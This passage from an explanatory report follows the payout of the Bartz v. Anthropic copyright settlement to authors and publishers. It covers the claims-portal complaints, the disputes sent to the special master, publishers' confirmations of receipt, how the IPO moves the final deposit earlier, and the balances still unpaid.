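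On October 23, Macmillan told its authors that it would reduce its claims on educational works to 50 percent. It cited the "unique nature of this particular case" and its own administrative burden, according to TAA's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*. For a textbook author on a 10 percent royalty, the change is worth about $1,250 per book over the two payments.

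### Complaints about the process

In late October, the textbook authors' association wrote to Martínez-Olguín about how JND was handling the disputes. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026) summarizes the letter from its executive director, Kim Pawlak. About three dozen claimants had asked the association for help. Pawlak wrote that:

- many authors missed the first email, which gave them only 30 days to act
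- it was unclear what they had to do to preserve a claim or get it to the special master
- many did not have their contracts or a contact at the publisher, and could not afford a lawyer
- the portal produced errors, lost people's changes and had no way to save unfinished work.

She asked the judge to make sure that authors did not lose disputes over technicalities and that they received clear instructions for reaching the special master. The judge had not ruled when PayAuthors described the letter, and no later ruling has been reported.

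Three dozen people are a tiny fraction of the claimants, but authors who missed the email had no reason to ask for help. The association's advice also supports the complaint about unclear instructions. Its September post told claimants with undisputed books that they only needed to review the email and the claim update. Its later guidance, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (TAA, 2026), told all claimants to log in and confirm their details to preserve their claims.

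Class counsel assured the association in September that the 30-day deadline was "more a guide than a rule", TAA reported. That helped anyone who read the association's blog, but an author who saw only the official email could easily have concluded that it was too late. In October, class counsel and Anthropic also proposed new website text explaining the portal, shared claims and the dispute deadlines. Pawlak's letter responded to that proposal.

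Class counsel cannot tell an individual author what split to demand, because they also represent the author's publisher. Authors therefore turned to their own organizations. Kenneth Saladin, a textbook author, gave the association $15,000 for its work on the settlement. He said this was probably more than the settlement would pay him.

#### One author's correspondence with the administrator

The portal still listed seven books by the writer Shelley Powers as disputed, though she and her publisher had submitted the same split. In an October 1 email to JND, which she published in *Anthropic Settlement* (Powers, 2026), she said she might take the matter to the judge.

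JND's chief executive, Jennifer Keough, replied three days later with everything Powers had asked for. Several of the books had moved into agreement, but the portal did not show it, and Powers's publisher had not known either. Keough also said that everyone would receive a list of their agreed books when the 60 days ended.

The reply was prompt and useful, but Powers had already drafted a court filing and knew how to submit it. Most authors would not have known they could file one. Her account also suggests that there were fewer disputes than the portal made it seem.

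The November notices caused more confusion. They told claimants who agreed with the listed payments to do nothing, but the page still had a "Next" button, which people had needed to click in September. Some authors warned others on the social network Bluesky that they had to click through to be paid. Powers corrected this in a second post. She added that one of her books had gone back into dispute only because of confusion over a name, and that another listed the same person under four spellings.

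JND's instruction was correct, and the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website repeated it. The design was still risky, because claimants could submit the dispute form only once.

### The special master

Nobody receives money for a disputed book until its owners agree or the special master decides.

As of November 18, the special master's procedure was not final, according to TAA, and JND planned to deal with disputed claims after Thanksgiving. TAA told authors that the special master would see a case only if they asked, but the Authors Guild wrote that unresolved disputes would eventually go to him, so asking is the safer course.

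The Guild has offered to represent its members before the special master. That could significantly help an author facing a publisher with its own legal department, since neither side can appeal the special master's decision.

### Late claims

The deadline for claims was March 30, but a small number of class members asked to file after the May hearing. In September, class counsel said they would send these requests to the judge within two weeks. No decision on them has been reported.

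Accepting late claims would cost other class members very little. A late claim creates a new share only if nobody else has claimed the book. Adding 100 books would have reduced the first payment for every other book by about 49 cents. The judge's main concern is likely to be fairness to people who missed the deadline and therefore didn't file a claim.

### Confirmation that payments went out

The novelist Courtney Milan had received her money by November 26, according to Faisal, who cites The Verge. Wizards of the Coast told The Seattle Times that it would pass on its share, about $1.2 million in total, to the writers of about 400 Dungeons & Dragons books that it owns outright. That total appears to include the second payment.

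Bloomsbury, which has a legal duty to keep investors informed, provided better confirmation. On December 7, it told the London Stock Exchange that it had received a first payment of $9.3 million, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, toplu telif davası kapsamında Harry Potter yayıncısı Bloomsbury’ye ilk ödemesini yaptı*. EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* adds that the company did not say how much more it expected or when.

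The amount also roughly indicates how much is still outstanding. In July, Bloomsbury reported in *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved* that it had 14,087 listed titles and would split the payments equally with authors. Its half of the first payment for all those titles would have been about $15.5 million. It received about 60 percent of that, which corresponds to roughly 8,400 titles at an even split.

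Likely reasons for the gap include disputes, unclaimed titles, reverted rights and books with a different split, so the 60 percent is not a reliable measure of the share of undisputed books. Other publishers may have done better or worse.

Nearly 450,000 books were claimed, including those in dispute. Faisal reported this as the number covered by the first round, but JND does not appear to have published how many books it has paid for.

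### The last $450 million

Anthropic's November share offering passed the $10 billion threshold that makes its final deposit due early. The offering raised $81.3 billion before the underwriters bought additional shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Under the agreement, the deposit is therefore due in December 2026 instead of September 2027. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), from a company that sells writing software, reached the same conclusion. The deadline is December 19 if the 30 days run from November 19, when trading began, or December 20 if they run from November 20, when Anthropic announced that the offering had closed. Both dates fall on a weekend.

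Some guidance for authors still gives the 2027 date. The textbook association's page, for example, was last updated the day before trading began.

Neither Anthropic nor class counsel appears to have publicly confirmed the new deadline, and there was no report by early December that the company had paid. The official website said only that the rest of each award would be paid after the final deposit. Faisal reported that the Authors Guild expects JND to send out the money quickly after the deposit.

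### What remains unpaid

| Money outstanding | Amount | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on books already paid for once | About $933 each, plus interest | Anthropic makes its last deposit |
| Books left out of the first distribution | About $3,136 each, plus interest | The co-owners agree or the special master decides; the last 30 percent also needs Anthropic's deposit |
| Rest of class counsel's fee | About $37.6 million | Anthropic makes its last deposit and, for $10.2 million of the fee, class counsel file their final accounting |
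| Unspent part of the cost reserve | Up to $18.2 million | The administrator finishes its work |

The fee appeals could still delay part of the second payment, because any reserve for them would come out of money class members are waiting for. Reserving the full $75 million that the other law firms once sought would hold back about $167 per book until the Ninth Circuit ruled.
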